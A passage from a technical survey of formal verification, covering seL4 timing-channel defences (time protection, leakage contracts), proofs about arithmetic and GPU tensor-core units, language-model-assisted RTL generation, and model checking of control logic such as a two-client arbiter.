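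The seL4 proofs establish that every system call returns. But a call can return before its work is complete, because the kernel abandons a long operation when an interrupt is waiting and restarts it later. If the operation began from scratch each time, frequent interrupts could prevent it from ever finishing.

Sewell and colleagues solved this problem for the operation that fills memory with zeros before the kernel creates new objects in it. A 16 MiB region consists of 65,536 chunks of 256 bytes, and the kernel cannot quickly determine from their contents which ones it has already cleared. They made the kernel's existing record of available space also mark the part that contains zeros, so an interrupted operation can continue from there. As long as each attempt clears at least one more chunk, the amount left to clear shrinks until the operation is complete. The change added 62 lines of C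 and removed 56, but adapting the proofs took an experienced engineer nine weeks.

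## Leaks through timing

A timing channel leaks information through how long something takes. Guest A can time its own instructions or an event that guest B causes, such as a network reply. The leak is a side channel if B reveals a secret by accident, and a covert channel if malicious code inside B (a Trojan) varies its behaviour to signal the secret to A. Covert channels can carry more data because the sender cooperates.

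### What a shared cache reveals

Suppose each page of the eight-page machine has four blocks, so A owns blocks 0 to 15 and B owns blocks 16 to 31. The processor's cache has four lines. Each line holds one block, and block n can only go into line n mod 4. Reading a block takes 4 cycles if it is in the cache (a hit) and 200 cycles if it is not (a miss). B keeps a table in blocks 20 to 23 and reads entry d, where d is a secret number from 0 to 3.

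1. A reads blocks 0, 1, 2 and 3, which fills the whole cache with A's data.
2. The kernel switches to B, whose secret is 2. B reads block 22, which belongs in line 2, so the cache discards A's block 2.
3. The kernel switches back to A, which reads its four blocks again and times each read.

| Block that A reads | Contents of its line before the read | Time in cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | block 0 | 4 |
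| 1 | block 1 | 4 |
| 2 | B's block 22 | 200 |
| 3 | block 3 | 4 |

A can infer from the slow read that B used line 2. Blocks 18, 22, 26 and 30 all go into that line, but if A knows where the table starts, it can work out that d is 2. A does this without reading any of B's memory, and both page tables are correct.

This technique, known as prime and probe, also works between two cores that share a cache. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) reproduced an earlier attack on GnuPG, an encryption program. The attacker watched the part of the cache that held the code of GnuPG's squaring function and could see each time GnuPG called it. Long gaps between calls indicated ones in the secret key, and short gaps zeros.

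### Reads that the program never makes

In the cache example, B's program really did read block 22. Speculative execution can leak data that a program never reads at all. When a processor reaches a branch, it predicts the outcome and starts on the next instructions before it knows whether the prediction was right. Consider this code in a kernel call where A chooses `i`:

```
if (i < size) {
    y = table[i];
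    z = other[y];
}
```

If `size` is 4 and `i` is 9, the condition is false, but a processor that predicts it is true starts both reads anyway. The first read fetches a value from outside the table, which could be one of B's secrets. If that value is 2, the second read fetches `other[2]`. Once the processor finds that the condition is false, it discards `y` and `z`, but the block containing `other[2]` stays in the cache. If each element of `other` fills one block, A can use prime and probe to find which element the processor fetched, and so learn the secret.

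*Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) describes such code as a simple variation of the first Spectre attack. The code is memory safe and checks the index correctly.

### What an ISA-level proof leaves out

The confidentiality proofs for seL4 and SeKVM do not rule out either leak. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) points out that these proofs cover only state that the ISA describes. The ISA does not describe time and mostly omits caches. In an ISA-level model of the first example, A reads the same four values whether d is 2 or 3, so the two runs look the same to A. In the second example, the code inside the `if` does not run in the model, so the two reads never occur.

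The same program can be safe on one processor and leak on another, so a better proof about the program alone would not help. Reineke gives the example of multiplying an input by a secret. Some processors multiply faster when an operand is zero, and others always take the same time.

Adding a full model of the microarchitecture to the proof is also impractical. Manufacturers deliberately leave its details unspecified so that they can change them, and Buckley and colleagues consider a complete model far too complex for formal reasoning. Researchers have therefore looked for proofs that require knowing what the timing depends on, but not the timing itself.

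### Time protection in seL4

An operating system can try to ensure that B leaves no trace in any hardware that A uses later. Ge and colleagues call this time protection and built it into an experimental version of seL4.

They partition the large caches by choosing which pages each guest receives. Suppose the cache in the example had eight lines, with block n in line n mod 8. The blocks of even-numbered pages would go into lines 0 to 3, and those of odd-numbered pages into lines 4 to 7. If A had only even pages and B only odd ones, neither could push the other's data out of the cache. Pages that compete for the same part of a cache have the same "colour". The number of colours is:

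colours = cache size / (page size × number of lines that can hold a given block)

Ge and colleagues tested an Intel Haswell processor with a 256 KiB level-two cache that can put each block into any of 8 lines. With 4 KiB pages, that gives 8 colours. The level-one data cache also has 8 possible lines per block but holds 32 KiB, so it has a single colour and the kernel cannot divide it this way.

The kernel's code also takes up space in the cache. When two processes had memory of different colours but shared one kernel, a Trojan could still send 395 bits a second by choosing which system calls to make. Ge and colleagues therefore gave each domain its own copy of the kernel, in memory of that domain's colour. The copies still share a small amount of data, which each must access without leaking information.

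The kernel must reset state inside the core, such as the level-one caches and branch predictors, whenever it switches domains. The reset can itself leak information, because it takes longer when the data cache has more changed data to write back to memory. On an Arm processor, a Trojan could use this to send 1.4 bits per signal. The kernel therefore pads each switch to a fixed length, 58.8 µs on Haswell. It also blocks interrupts that belong to other domains, since a Trojan could otherwise signal another domain by setting a timer to interrupt it.

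None of this works if two domains use one core at the same time. A core with hyperthreading runs several threads at once, so all of them must belong to the same domain.

Ge and colleagues measured each channel in millibits, thousandths of a bit that an attacker learns on average from one signal. The last column shows the highest value that could plausibly come from measurement noise alone:

| Channel on Haswell | No protection | Time protection | Noise limit |
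|---|---|---|---|
| Level-one data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Level-one instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cache of address translations (TLB) | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Level-two cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |

The remaining leak through the instruction cache is negligible, but the level-two cache still clearly leaks. Ge and colleagues suspect the cause is the prefetcher, which loads data the program is likely to need soon. With the prefetcher off, the leak fell to 6.4 millibits, still slightly above the noise limit of 4.1. The processor had no instruction for resetting the prefetcher.

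The overhead was low. A switch on Haswell took 30 µs before padding, compared with 271 µs for emptying all the caches and less than 1 µs for an unprotected switch. Domains typically run for 10 ms or more between switches. Most programs in a standard benchmark suite slowed by less than 2% on Haswell and less than 1% on Arm when limited to half the cache, though one took 6.5% longer on Arm. Some programs that shared a core with an attacker ran faster than they did without protection, because the attacker could no longer push their data out of the cache.

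### From a design to a conditional theorem

In 2018, Ge and colleagues wrote that proving the complete absence of timing channels in a non-trivial system was beyond the formal methods of the day. A year later, Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019), in *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, argued that it was feasible on suitable hardware. Their idea is to treat the duration of a step as an unknown function f:

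duration = f(hardware state that the step depends on)

The proof does not require knowing f. If the relevant hardware state is the same in two runs with different secrets, any f gives the same duration. In the cache example, A's read of block 2 takes 4 or 200 cycles depending on what line 2 contains. If B cannot change that line, B cannot affect the duration of the read.

The proof has three cases. The time an ordinary instruction in A's program takes depends only on A's part of the shared caches and on core state that the kernel has reset. The time a system call takes also depends on the kernel's code and data, so each domain has its own copy of them. For a switch between domains, the proof must show that the kernel waits until the fixed time, which only requires comparing two clock values. This turns the question about time into one about which state each domain can change, and the seL4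 proofs already address questions of that kind.

The padding must cover the worst-case execution time (WCET) of the switch. The proof assumes a bound on this time, but only a rough estimate exists for the current seL4. If the bound is too low, some switches will run past the fixed time and leak information again.

The plan was harder to carry out than it had looked because cache contents depend on the order of memory accesses, which neither the compiler nor the processor guarantees. Buckley and colleagues therefore replaced the exact sequence with a set of "touched addresses", which contains every address a step might access. For `map(A, 2, 3)`, the set could include all of A's table, even though the call writes only one slot. The proof covers every possible sequence of reads, writes and cache flushes within the set.

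A theorem proved in Isabelle shows that, under three conditions, confidentiality still holds when a kernel model is extended with caches, other microarchitectural state and a clock. The original model must satisfy a version of seL4's confidentiality property that also covers the touched addresses. Every step must touch only memory in the running domain's partition, and every domain switch must reset and pad correctly. The theorem covers only a single core without hyperthreading and domains that never communicate.

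Even a one-way message from A to B can leak information from B to A. If A may notify B but B may not reply, the time A needs to send the notification can depend on the state of B's part of the cache. Padding the call would not be enough, because the call also leaves traces in the core's own caches, which A can probe. Buckley and colleagues left this case for future work.

The theorem requires hardware with caches that can be partitioned and an operation that resets everything else within a known maximum time. Earlier work had added a suitable instruction, `fence.t`, to the open RISC-V core CVA6. It resets all the hidden state in the core and can wait for a specified minimum time. It increased the chip area by 0.4% and took no longer than flushing the level-one data cache.

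The formal work also exposed a mistake in the 2018 design. Ge and colleagues had loaded the kernel's shared data into the cache at every switch so that its state would always be the same. Buckley and colleagues found that ordinary reads guarantee this only if one knows exactly how the cache chooses which data to discard. In their version, the domains share almost no data, and the kernel always reads the data they do share in the same order. On CVA6, a channel through the kernel's code measured 9.6 millibits with a shared kernel and 0.1 millibits, the noise limit, with separate copies.

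In 2023, Buckley and colleagues had added touched addresses to seL4's abstract specification and were repairing the proofs this change had broken. They had made no significant progress on the refinement proofs, so the theorem's conditions remained unproved for seL4's C code.

### Contracts about what may leak

Time protection does not stop B from revealing a secret through its own running time. If B takes longer to encrypt a message with some keys than with others, anyone who can see when the result arrives may learn about the key. Heiser and colleagues suggest delaying the result until a fixed time, which a system designer would have to choose. A programmer can instead write a program whose timing does not depend on secrets, but must then know what affects the timing.

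A leakage contract supplies this information. It lists everything a processor may reveal through timing, in terms of the instructions it executes. For example, a contract might reveal the outcome of every branch and the address of every memory access. Running a program according to the ISA and writing down what the contract reveals at each step produces a contract trace. A processor satisfies the contract if:

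for all starting states s and t with the same microarchitectural state: if contract(s) = contract(t), then attacker(s) = attacker(t)

Here contract(s) is the contract trace of the run from s, and attacker(s) is what an attacker observes in each clock cycle of the same run on the hardware. The caches and predictors must start in the same state, because otherwise the timing could differ for reasons unrelated to the program's data.

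Suppose a program should return x if a secret bit b is 1, and 0 if it is not. A branch on b could reveal the secret, so the programmer writes `r = b * x`. The processor multiplies in one cycle if an operand is zero and in four cycles otherwise. With x = 6 and the contract above, the two runs are:

| | b = 0 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract trace | empty | empty |
| Duration of the multiplication | 1 cycle | 4 cycles |

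The traces are equal but the timing differs, so the processor violates the contract. Its designers can make every multiplication take four cycles, or they can weaken the contract so that its traces also record whether an operand is zero. The processor satisfies the weaker contract, but the program is no longer secure under it, because the traces for b = 0 and b = 1 now differ.

The programmer can fix this by writing `r = x & -b`, where `&` keeps only the bits that are 1 in both numbers. In binary, −1 is all ones, so the result is x when b is 1 and 0 when b is 0. This code has no branch, memory access or multiplication, so both traces are empty. If the processor satisfies the weaker contract, the timing must also be the same.

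In constant-time programming, which cryptographers have long used, secrets must not affect branches, memory addresses or the operands of instructions with variable timing. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) shows that the verified cryptographic library HACL* relies on the assumption that integer multiplication always takes the same time, which is false on some Arm and older Intel-compatible processors.

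The Spectre code violates such contracts in the same way. According to the ISA, the `if` fails and neither read takes place. The contract trace therefore contains nothing about the secret, yet the hardware reveals it. Either the contract must also cover instructions that the processor executes after a wrong prediction, or the processor must prevent secrets from affecting the timing of those instructions.

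### Checking a contract against RTL

The formula involves four runs, two of the ISA and two of the hardware. If the processor implements its ISA correctly, tools can drop the ISA runs and read the contract trace from the circuit as each instruction completes. A model checker then takes two copies of the RTL that start with different data, assumes their contract traces are equal, and searches for a cycle in which an attacker could tell the copies apart.

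LeaVe, a tool built on this principle, has verified three small open-source RISC-V cores: DarkRISCV, Sodor-2 and Ibex. To cover runs of any length, it automatically searches for invariants that relate the two copies, such as both having instructions in the same pipeline stages. Reineke reports that another method, Contract Shadow Logic, has verified Sodor-2 and a simple out-of-order processor.

Lau and colleagues criticise both tools for assuming that the processor is functionally correct, which someone has to prove separately. The tools also typically assume that no interrupts occur, and bigger designs quickly have too many possible states for the tools to handle.

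Someone also has to write the contract. If it leaves out a leak, programs that follow it are not safe. If it reveals too much, it rules out safe programs. For example, a contract that reveals every operand would forbid any use of secret data. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (Wang, Mohr and colleagues, 2025) presents LeaSyn, a tool that constructs a contract from the RTL. The user provides a template listing the facts that the contract could reveal.

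LeaSyn simulates pairs of programs and chooses the contract that accounts for every observed difference while revealing as little else as possible. The paper's example is a processor whose divider takes 32 cycles, or 1 if the divisor is 0 or 1. The first tests contain no divisions by 0 or 1, so the first contract does not reveal the divisor. A bounded model checker then finds two runs, with divisors 0 and 5, that reveal the same information under this contract but take different times. LeaSyn adds them to its tests and chooses a new contract that reveals the divisor. Once the bounded checks find no more counterexamples, LeaSyn uses LeaVe's method to prove the contract for runs of any length.

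The new contract is correct but stricter than necessary, because it treats divisors 7 and 8 as distinguishable even though both take 32 cycles. A contract that reveals only whether the divisor is 0 or 1 would be better, but LeaSyn can find it only if the user includes those facts in the template. Wang and colleagues found provably correct contracts for six open-source RISC-V processors from three families, each in less than 48 hours.

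### Granite and the enclave proof

Lau and colleagues prove functional correctness and the leakage contract together in the proof assistant Rocq. Their processor has a four-stage pipeline and implements a subset of RISC-V. It predicts branches and supports exceptions, interrupts and input and output. The central claim is that some function f exists such that:

what the attacker observes = f(public inputs, contract trace)

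To find f, Lau and colleagues use a second copy of the processor, the shadow core, which runs the same program but has no access to secret data. When its next action depends on such data, the shadow core uses information from the contract trace. For a branch, the trace contains the outcome. For a multiplication, it contains whether an operand is zero, and the shadow core multiplies either zeros or arbitrary non-zero numbers accordingly. Lau and colleagues proved that the shadow core's timing matches the real processor's in every cycle, so the real timing cannot depend on any secret data beyond what the contract trace contains.

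Interrupts create the same problem as the call `place`, whose specification left open which slot the kernel would choose. The ISA lets a processor handle an interrupt after any of several instructions, so a processor could leak a secret bit by responding immediately if the bit is 1 and waiting if it is 0. Granite rules this out by requiring the choice of when to respond to depend only on public information.

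The proof also revealed a gap in the contract. At first, the contract listed only branch outcomes, memory addresses and whether a multiplication had a zero operand as information that could leak. But a program can also write a secret into the register that holds the address the processor jumps to when an interrupt arrives, and the next interrupt exposes it. Lau and colleagues could complete the proof only after they extended the contract to cover writes to the interrupt settings.

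They then connected the hardware proof to a program. In about two days, they wrote a tool that checks whether machine code follows the constant-time rules and proved the tool correct. It approved a compiled version of the cipher Salsa20 in under a second. The combined theorem states that the timing of this program on this processor is independent of the key and the message. The contract no longer appears in the theorem, so an error in the contract cannot invalidate the result.

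The design has no verified caches. Lau and colleagues assume a memory whose response time may depend on addresses but not on the data stored there. They also trust the 200 lines of code that translate the circuit into a standard hardware language. The processor runs a single hardware thread. Standard tools can synthesise it for a programmable chip, but Lau and colleagues have not yet tested it as part of a complete system.

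An earlier proof from MIT (2024) concerns enclaves, programs that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The proof combines Rocq with an SMT solver to show that an enclave's timing is isolated from other software. According to Lau and colleagues, it works at the level of individual clock cycles but doesn't establish that the processor executes instructions correctly. An isolation theorem shows that one program's activity doesn't affect another's timing, but it doesn't specify what a program's own code may reveal, as a leakage contract does.

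### Commercial processors and GPUs

These hardware proofs all cover designs far simpler than a server processor, which has many out-of-order cores and several levels of cache. One tool, VeloCT, works on BOOM, a more complex out-of-order RISC-V core. But it only identifies instructions that are safe to use with secret data, and it excludes all branches and memory accesses, even those that involve only public data.

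Manufacturers don't publish the RTL of their commercial processors, so outside researchers can't attempt such proofs. Reineke thinks the designs are probably too complex even for the manufacturers to verify with current methods. Arm and Intel offer modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process, but these guarantees are not a full contract because they don't rule out timing differences caused by speculative execution.

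Researchers can still test finished chips. The tool Revizor generates programs and pairs of inputs with equal contract traces, runs them on the processor and looks for differences. Researchers later used this method to find previously unknown speculative leaks in Intel and AMD processors.

None of the processors in these proofs is a GPU. To verify a contract for a commercial GPU, researchers would again need its RTL. The proof would also have to cover many threads competing for caches and memory, and Granite covers only one thread.

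### Contention on shared buses

Partitioning and resetting both work on stored state, but a bus between processor cores and memory can leak information without storing anything. A Trojan on one core sends a 1 by flooding the bus with requests and a 0 by staying idle. An attacker on another core sends its own requests and measures how much capacity is left. The kernel therefore cannot close this channel by resetting the bus or colouring it.

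The hardware would have to guarantee each domain a fixed share of the bus, for instance through regular time slots. Intel has a feature that limits how much memory bandwidth each core uses, but Ge and colleagues note that its limits are too approximate to prevent a covert channel. They therefore assume that only one domain runs at any time, across all cores. A cloud provider couldn't accept this restriction, because its business depends on running many customers' machines at once.

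Heiser and colleagues considered this channel a minor concern for cloud servers in 2019, because a Trojan in a virtual machine can already send data out over the network and doesn't need the bus. They also thought accidental leaks through a bus were probably impossible, because contention doesn't reveal which addresses the victim uses. This argument is not a proof, and some secrets can be inferred from the timing of a program's activity alone. In the GnuPG attack, the attacker used the cache address only to identify the squaring function, and worked out the key from the time between calls.

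## Arithmetic units, including those that multiply matrices

Chip companies have formally verified arithmetic in commercial designs for decades. Arithmetic units suit formal verification because their specification already exists. For integers, it is ordinary addition or multiplication, cut to the width of the result. For floating-point numbers, the IEEE 754 standard requires the exact result of an operation, rounded to a number that the format can represent. The output also depends only on the current operands, so the proof needs few invariants.

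A fault in Intel's Pentium processor, which cost the company $475 million, gave manufacturers a strong reason to invest in such proofs. In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that the Pentium got some divisions wrong. For example, it calculated 4,195,835 / 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. The divider used a table to find each digit of the quotient, and a few entries were missing. Intel estimated that one in nine billion random divisions would be wrong, which explains why testing had missed the fault.

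Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann used the theorem prover ACL2 to show that the division program of AMD's K5 processor rounds every result correctly. Russinoff proved similar theorems about multiplication, division and square root in the register-transfer-level design of a later AMD processor, the K7. In 2009, Intel engineers reported that they had used formal verification as the main check on the Core i7's execution units and had dropped coverage-driven testing of those units. The project took about twenty person-years.

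### One input, two designs

The usual method is equivalence checking. The reference is often a C or C++ program written by the chip's architects, and Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRTL*, describe commercial tools from Synopsys and Cadence that compare such programs with RTL. For unknown inputs a and b, the solver has to decide whether this can be true:

reference(a, b) ≠ circuit(a, b)

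Suppose the reference multiplies two unsigned 8-bit numbers. The circuit splits each number into two 4-bit halves, a = 16a₁ + a₀ and b = 16b₁ + b₀, and uses four small multipliers:

ab = 256a₁b₁ + 16(a₁b₀ + a₀b₁) + a₀b₀

Each small product is at most 225 and fits into 8 bits. The sum in brackets can reach 450 and needs 9 bits. If the designer provides only 8, the solver can return the counterexample a = b = 255, for which the reference gives 65,025 and the circuit gives 60,929. With a ninth bit, the two designs give the same result for every input.

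A real multiplier may take several clock cycles, so the engineer also has to specify in which cycle the tool should compare the outputs.

An 8-bit multiplier has only 65,536 pairs of inputs, so a computer can try them all. A 32-bit multiplier has 2⁶⁴ pairs, which is too many to try in practice.

### Why multipliers are hard for solvers

A solver can often compare two large circuits quickly by finding internal signals that always match. Multipliers have few such signals because the reference and the circuit being checked may add the same intermediate products in completely different orders, so that only the final sums agree. The middle bits of the result also depend on almost every input bit, so the solver has few ways to simplify the problem.

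Decomposition divides the problem into parts that a solver can handle. In the example above, the tool can first check the four small multipliers, each with 256 pairs of inputs. It can then treat their outputs as four unknown numbers and check the shifts and additions without reasoning about multiplication. For a floating-point adder, engineers can split the proof into cases by the difference between the two exponents, so that the circuit shifts the smaller number by a fixed distance in each case.

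Algebraic methods turn each gate into a polynomial whose variables are 0 or 1. An AND gate becomes xy and an XOR gate becomes x + y − 2xy. A half adder, which adds two bits, uses an AND gate for the carry c and an XOR gate for the sum bit s. It must satisfy 2c + s = x + y, and substituting the gates gives:

2xy + (x + y − 2xy) = x + y

For a multiplier, the tool starts with the equation that the output equals the product of the inputs. It works back from the outputs, replacing each signal with the polynomial of the gate that produces it, and checks that all the terms cancel. In heavily optimised circuits, the polynomials can become enormous before they cancel.

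A person using a theorem prover can prove a multiplier design correct for every width at once, for instance by induction on the number of intermediate products. But the proof follows the structure of the design, so a redesign may require a new proof.

### When the order of addition matters

A matrix unit computes D = AB + C for small matrices. NVIDIA calls its units tensor cores, and AMD calls them matrix cores. Each element of D is a sum of k products and a starting value c:

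d = c + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₖbₖ

The order of additions can change the result with floating-point numbers, but not with integers as long as nothing overflows. For example, half precision has 11 significant bits, so between 2048 and 4096 it can represent only even numbers. The sum 2048 + 1 lies exactly halfway between 2048 and 2050, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to the number whose last significant bit is 0, which is 2048. Therefore (2048 + 1) + 1 gives 2048, while 2048 + (1 + 1) gives 2050.

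IEEE 754 defines each addition but not the order of a series of additions, so two different sums of the same numbers can both follow the standard. A specification for a matrix unit must therefore also fix the order of the additions, the number of bits kept in intermediate results, and where and how the unit rounds. *MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found no public document that specifies these details for current GPUs. According to *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025), a newer industry standard covers the low-precision number formats but not the arithmetic.

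Most tensor cores add several numbers at once. They shift the numbers to line up with the largest, cut off all bits beyond a fixed width, add what remains, and round the total once. This takes less circuitry than rounding after every addition.

Researchers have worked out the details by testing GPUs. Khattak and Mikaitis modelled eleven NVIDIA GPUs, and Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, modelled three generations from AMD. To see how the designs differ, let u = 2⁻²³, the gap between 1 and the next single-precision number. Suppose c is 1, the first and fifth of eight products are 1.5u, and the rest are 0. The exact sum is 1 + 3u. For half-precision inputs and a single-precision result, the models give:

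| GPU | Products per step | Treatment of low bits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 4 | cuts them after 23 binary places | 1 + 2u |
| NVIDIA A100 | 8 | cuts them after 24 places | 1 + 3u |
| NVIDIA H100 and B200 | 16 | cuts them after 25 places | 1 + 3u |
| AMD MI100 | 4 | keeps them all, then rounds the step's total | 1 + 4u |
| AMD MI210 and MI250 | 4, added in pairs | rounds after every addition | 1 + 4u |
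| AMD MI300X | 8 | cuts them after 24 places, then adds c | 1 + 3u |

The V100 truncates each product of 1.5u to u and returns 1 + 2u. The MI100 adds the first product exactly to get 1 + 1.5u, a tie that it rounds to 1 + 2u. It then adds the second product to get 1 + 3.5u, another tie, which it rounds to 1 + 4u. Without a specification, nobody can say that any of these results is wrong.

The result can even depend on which factors gave a product its value. On the V100, Khattak and Mikaitis added two products of u to a product of 2.25. The result was 2.25 + 2u when the 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5, but 2.25 when it came from 1 × 2.25. In the first case, the hardware treats the product as a number with exponent 0 and keeps 23 binary places. In the second, the exponent is 1, so the last place is worth 2u and both small products are dropped.

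Increasing one of the numbers being added can also reduce the computed sum. *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* identifies this problem in adders that don't normalise intermediate results by readjusting their exponents after each addition. In the V100 model, suppose the adder adds c to four products, each equal to u/2, where u is 2⁻²³. If c is 1 − u/2, the largest single-precision number below 1, the adder keeps all four products and returns 1 + u. If c is 1, the exponent is higher, so the adder cuts off all four products and returns 1.

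### Formal models of tensor cores

Valpey (2025) modelled the tensor cores of NVIDIA's Volta, Turing and Ampere generations as formulas for an SMT solver, covering the order of additions, the internal precision and the rounding. Given two candidate designs, the solver searches for an input on which their results differ. Running that input on a real GPU shows which candidate to reject. Earlier researchers designed such inputs by hand.

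Valpey found that tensor cores cut off the low bits of each number before adding them, which corrected earlier reports that they round the sum towards zero. For c = 1 and two products of 1.5u in the same step, the V100 gives 1 + 2u, whereas rounding the sum towards zero would give 1 + 3u. Valpey also found that an adder for five numbers needs three extra bits for carries.

The model can also be used to examine software. Two published algorithms imitate single-precision multiplication on half-precision tensor cores. The solver showed that the newer algorithm, designed to be more accurate, is less accurate than the older one for certain inputs.

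But a proof about a model applies to the GPU only if the model matches the hardware. Khattak and Mikaitis report that none of the earlier studies, including the solver-based one, had described the effect of 1.5 × 1.5. They rebuilt an early model of the V100 and compared it with the hardware on 100,000 random inputs. The results differed for 55.4% of the inputs, whereas their own final model had no mismatches.

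The method starts with inputs that each target one suspected feature, such as the number of bits kept. It then compares the model with the GPU on ten million random inputs at a time and refines the model after each mismatch. These tests missed one feature, which came to light only after a user on GitHub reported a discrepancy. For extremely small products, the hardware stops lowering the exponent it uses to line up the numbers, so it cuts off more bits than the model predicted.

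In *MMA-Sim*, Xie and colleagues used a similar method for ten GPU architectures and needed nine algorithms to describe them. They tested each instruction on more than a million sets of random matrices. Khattak and colleagues later found that the paper gives the width of one step on the MI300 series as 31 binary places instead of 32, although the accompanying code uses the correct width.

These tests are good evidence but not a proof. A dot product of 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers has about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs. A proof would have to compare the model with the RTL, which NVIDIA and AMD don't publish. The companies may have such proofs, but customers can't check them.

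### Proofs for open designs

Researchers can attempt such a proof when the RTL is public. *TensorLift* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines Gemmini, an open-source Berkeley accelerator with a 16 × 16 grid of 8-bit integer units. The paper's tool extracts each instruction's effect from the RTL and condenses it into a short description. For one unit, it reduced 686 lines to 49, whose core is a dot product, an addition and a limit on the size of the result. The solver Z3 proved that the descriptions of the central calculation and data movement match the extracted effects. Gao and colleagues only tested the remaining operations. Because the units use integers, the proof didn't have to account for rounding.

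This specification comes from the circuit itself, so it would include any design error. The same is true of *SVApshot*, a tool that Homs, Palomar and colleagues (2026) present in *Will AI mess my RTL?* A language model writes assertions about existing RTL, and a model checker keeps those it can prove. If an assertion fails after someone changes the design, the design's behaviour has changed. Homs and colleagues tried the tool on 14 modules, including multiplication and division units. If applied to the Pentium's divider, SVApshot would have treated the missing table entries as correct.

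### Language models that write arithmetic circuits

*FormalRTL* starts from an independent reference in C. A compiler first analyses which functions of the C program depend on which others. For each function, starting with those that depend on no others, a language model writes the RTL and a harness for the comparison. The equivalence checker hw-cbmc then either proves the two versions equivalent or returns a counterexample, which the language model has up to 20 attempts to use in correcting the RTL.

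Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and ran the process 20 times for each module. The units were for half precision and for HiFloat8, an 8-bit format for Huawei's Ascend AI chips:

| Unit | Lines of RTL, including submodules | Correct at first | Correct after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-precision adder | 1,130 | 65% | 100% |
| Half-precision multiplier | 566 | 15% | 95% |
| HiFloat8 adder | 818 | 70% | 100% |
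| HiFloat8 adder over several cycles | 982 | 20% | 70% |
| HiFloat8 multiplier | 684 | 95% | 100% |
| HiFloat8 multiplier over several cycles | 757 | 60% | 80% |

The percentages are for the top module of each design, after the modules below it have passed, so they overstate the chance of completing a whole design. For example, the half-precision adder needs one module that succeeded in 85% of runs and another that succeeded in 95%, so the chance of completing the whole adder is at most about 81%.

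Without the counterexamples, the success rate on one HiFloat8 module fell from 95% to 55%. Dividing the work the same way the C program is divided mattered even more for large designs. The language model never succeeded when it had to write the half-precision adder in one piece.

The circuits were correct but not competitive. The HiFloat8 multiplier took up 37% more area than an engineer's design and had an 85% longer delay. The correctness guarantee depends on the harness, which a language model wrote and nobody proved correct, and on the C reference. Li and colleagues took the half-precision reference from an established library but wrote the HiFloat8 reference themselves. All of these units are much smaller than a tensor core, and Li and colleagues left complex control logic for future work.

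### From correct sums to a neural network

A unit can meet its specification and still be unsuitable for training a neural network. For 8-bit floating-point inputs, the H100's dedicated tensor-core instructions keep only 13 binary places. If the running total is 1, adding 16,384 products of 2⁻¹⁴ one after another should give 2, but each product is too small to change the total, so it stays at 1. An equivalence proof would still succeed if the reference also kept 13 places. Xie and colleagues cite studies in which this loss of precision, and the MI200 series' replacement of extremely small numbers with zero, reduced the accuracy of trained networks.

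The same network can also give different answers on two GPUs that both work as designed. A language model assigns a score to each possible next word. If two scores are almost equal, a difference in the last bit can change which word ranks first, and the rest of the text may then differ.

Even with exact arithmetic, a network can give wrong or harmful answers, because these also depend on its weights, the numbers it learned during training. A multiplier's specification defines only the product of two numbers, so it is the same whether the weights belong to a network that recognises tumours reliably or one that overlooks them.

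## Control logic: processors, memory systems and controllers

Control logic determines what happens in a chip and when, such as which core may use the memory next or when a result reaches its register. If this logic fails, a correctly computed result can still be lost. *A Methodology to Verify Functionality, Security, and Trust for RISC-V Cores* lists a bug in which the open-source processor Rocket did not write the result of a division back to its register.

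The behaviour of control logic, unlike the output of an arithmetic unit, depends on everything that has happened since the chip started. A proof must therefore cover every state the chip can reach after any number of clock cycles.

### An arbiter for two clients

An arbiter decides who may use a shared resource. Suppose clients A and B share a memory that can serve only one of them at a time. The arbiter has four one-bit registers, all initially 0. Two of them record its choice, and the other two tell the clients to go ahead. In each clock cycle, it does the following:

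```
if (busy) {
    grantA = 0;
    grantB = 0;
} else {
    grantA = pickA;
    grantB = pickB;
    pickA  = requestA;
    pickB  = requestB && !requestA;
}
```

The inputs `busy`, `requestA` and `requestB` can change in every cycle. The property P is that `grantA` and `grantB` are never both 1. (B may wait forever if A keeps asking, but that doesn't violate P.)

Bounded model checking searches all runs of up to k cycles from the initial state. This arbiter can reach nine of its 16 states, all within two cycles, so k = 2 covers every reachable state. But the check doesn't show that k = 2 is enough, and a larger design may need billions of cycles to reach some of its states.

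A proof "to depth 50" therefore doesn't rule out errors after the first 50 cycles, which last 50 nanoseconds at a billion cycles a second. Suppose the arbiter also counted its grants in an 8-bit counter and, by mistake, granted both requests when the counter overflowed. The first overflow would come after 256 grants, so a 50-cycle check would miss the error.

Induction removes the bound. With I for the initial states and T for one clock cycle, the tool has to prove two formulas:

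- I(s) ⇒ P(s)
- P(s) ∧ T(s, s′) ⇒ P(s′)

The second formula fails for the arbiter. P is true in a state where both picks are 1 and both grants are 0, but if `busy` is also 0, both grants become 1 in the next cycle. *CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a state a counterexample to induction. The arbiter can never reach this state, so the counterexample doesn't reveal a bug.

In k-induction, the tool can assume that P has held for k cycles in a row. If the arbiter had no `busy` input, k = 2 would be enough, because the picks in the second cycle would come from the requests, which never set both picks to 1. With `busy`, no k is enough, because the arbiter could stay in the unreachable state for any number of busy cycles and then grant both requests. Tools can also require the k states to be all different, which solves this example at k = 3, but larger designs may need an enormous k.

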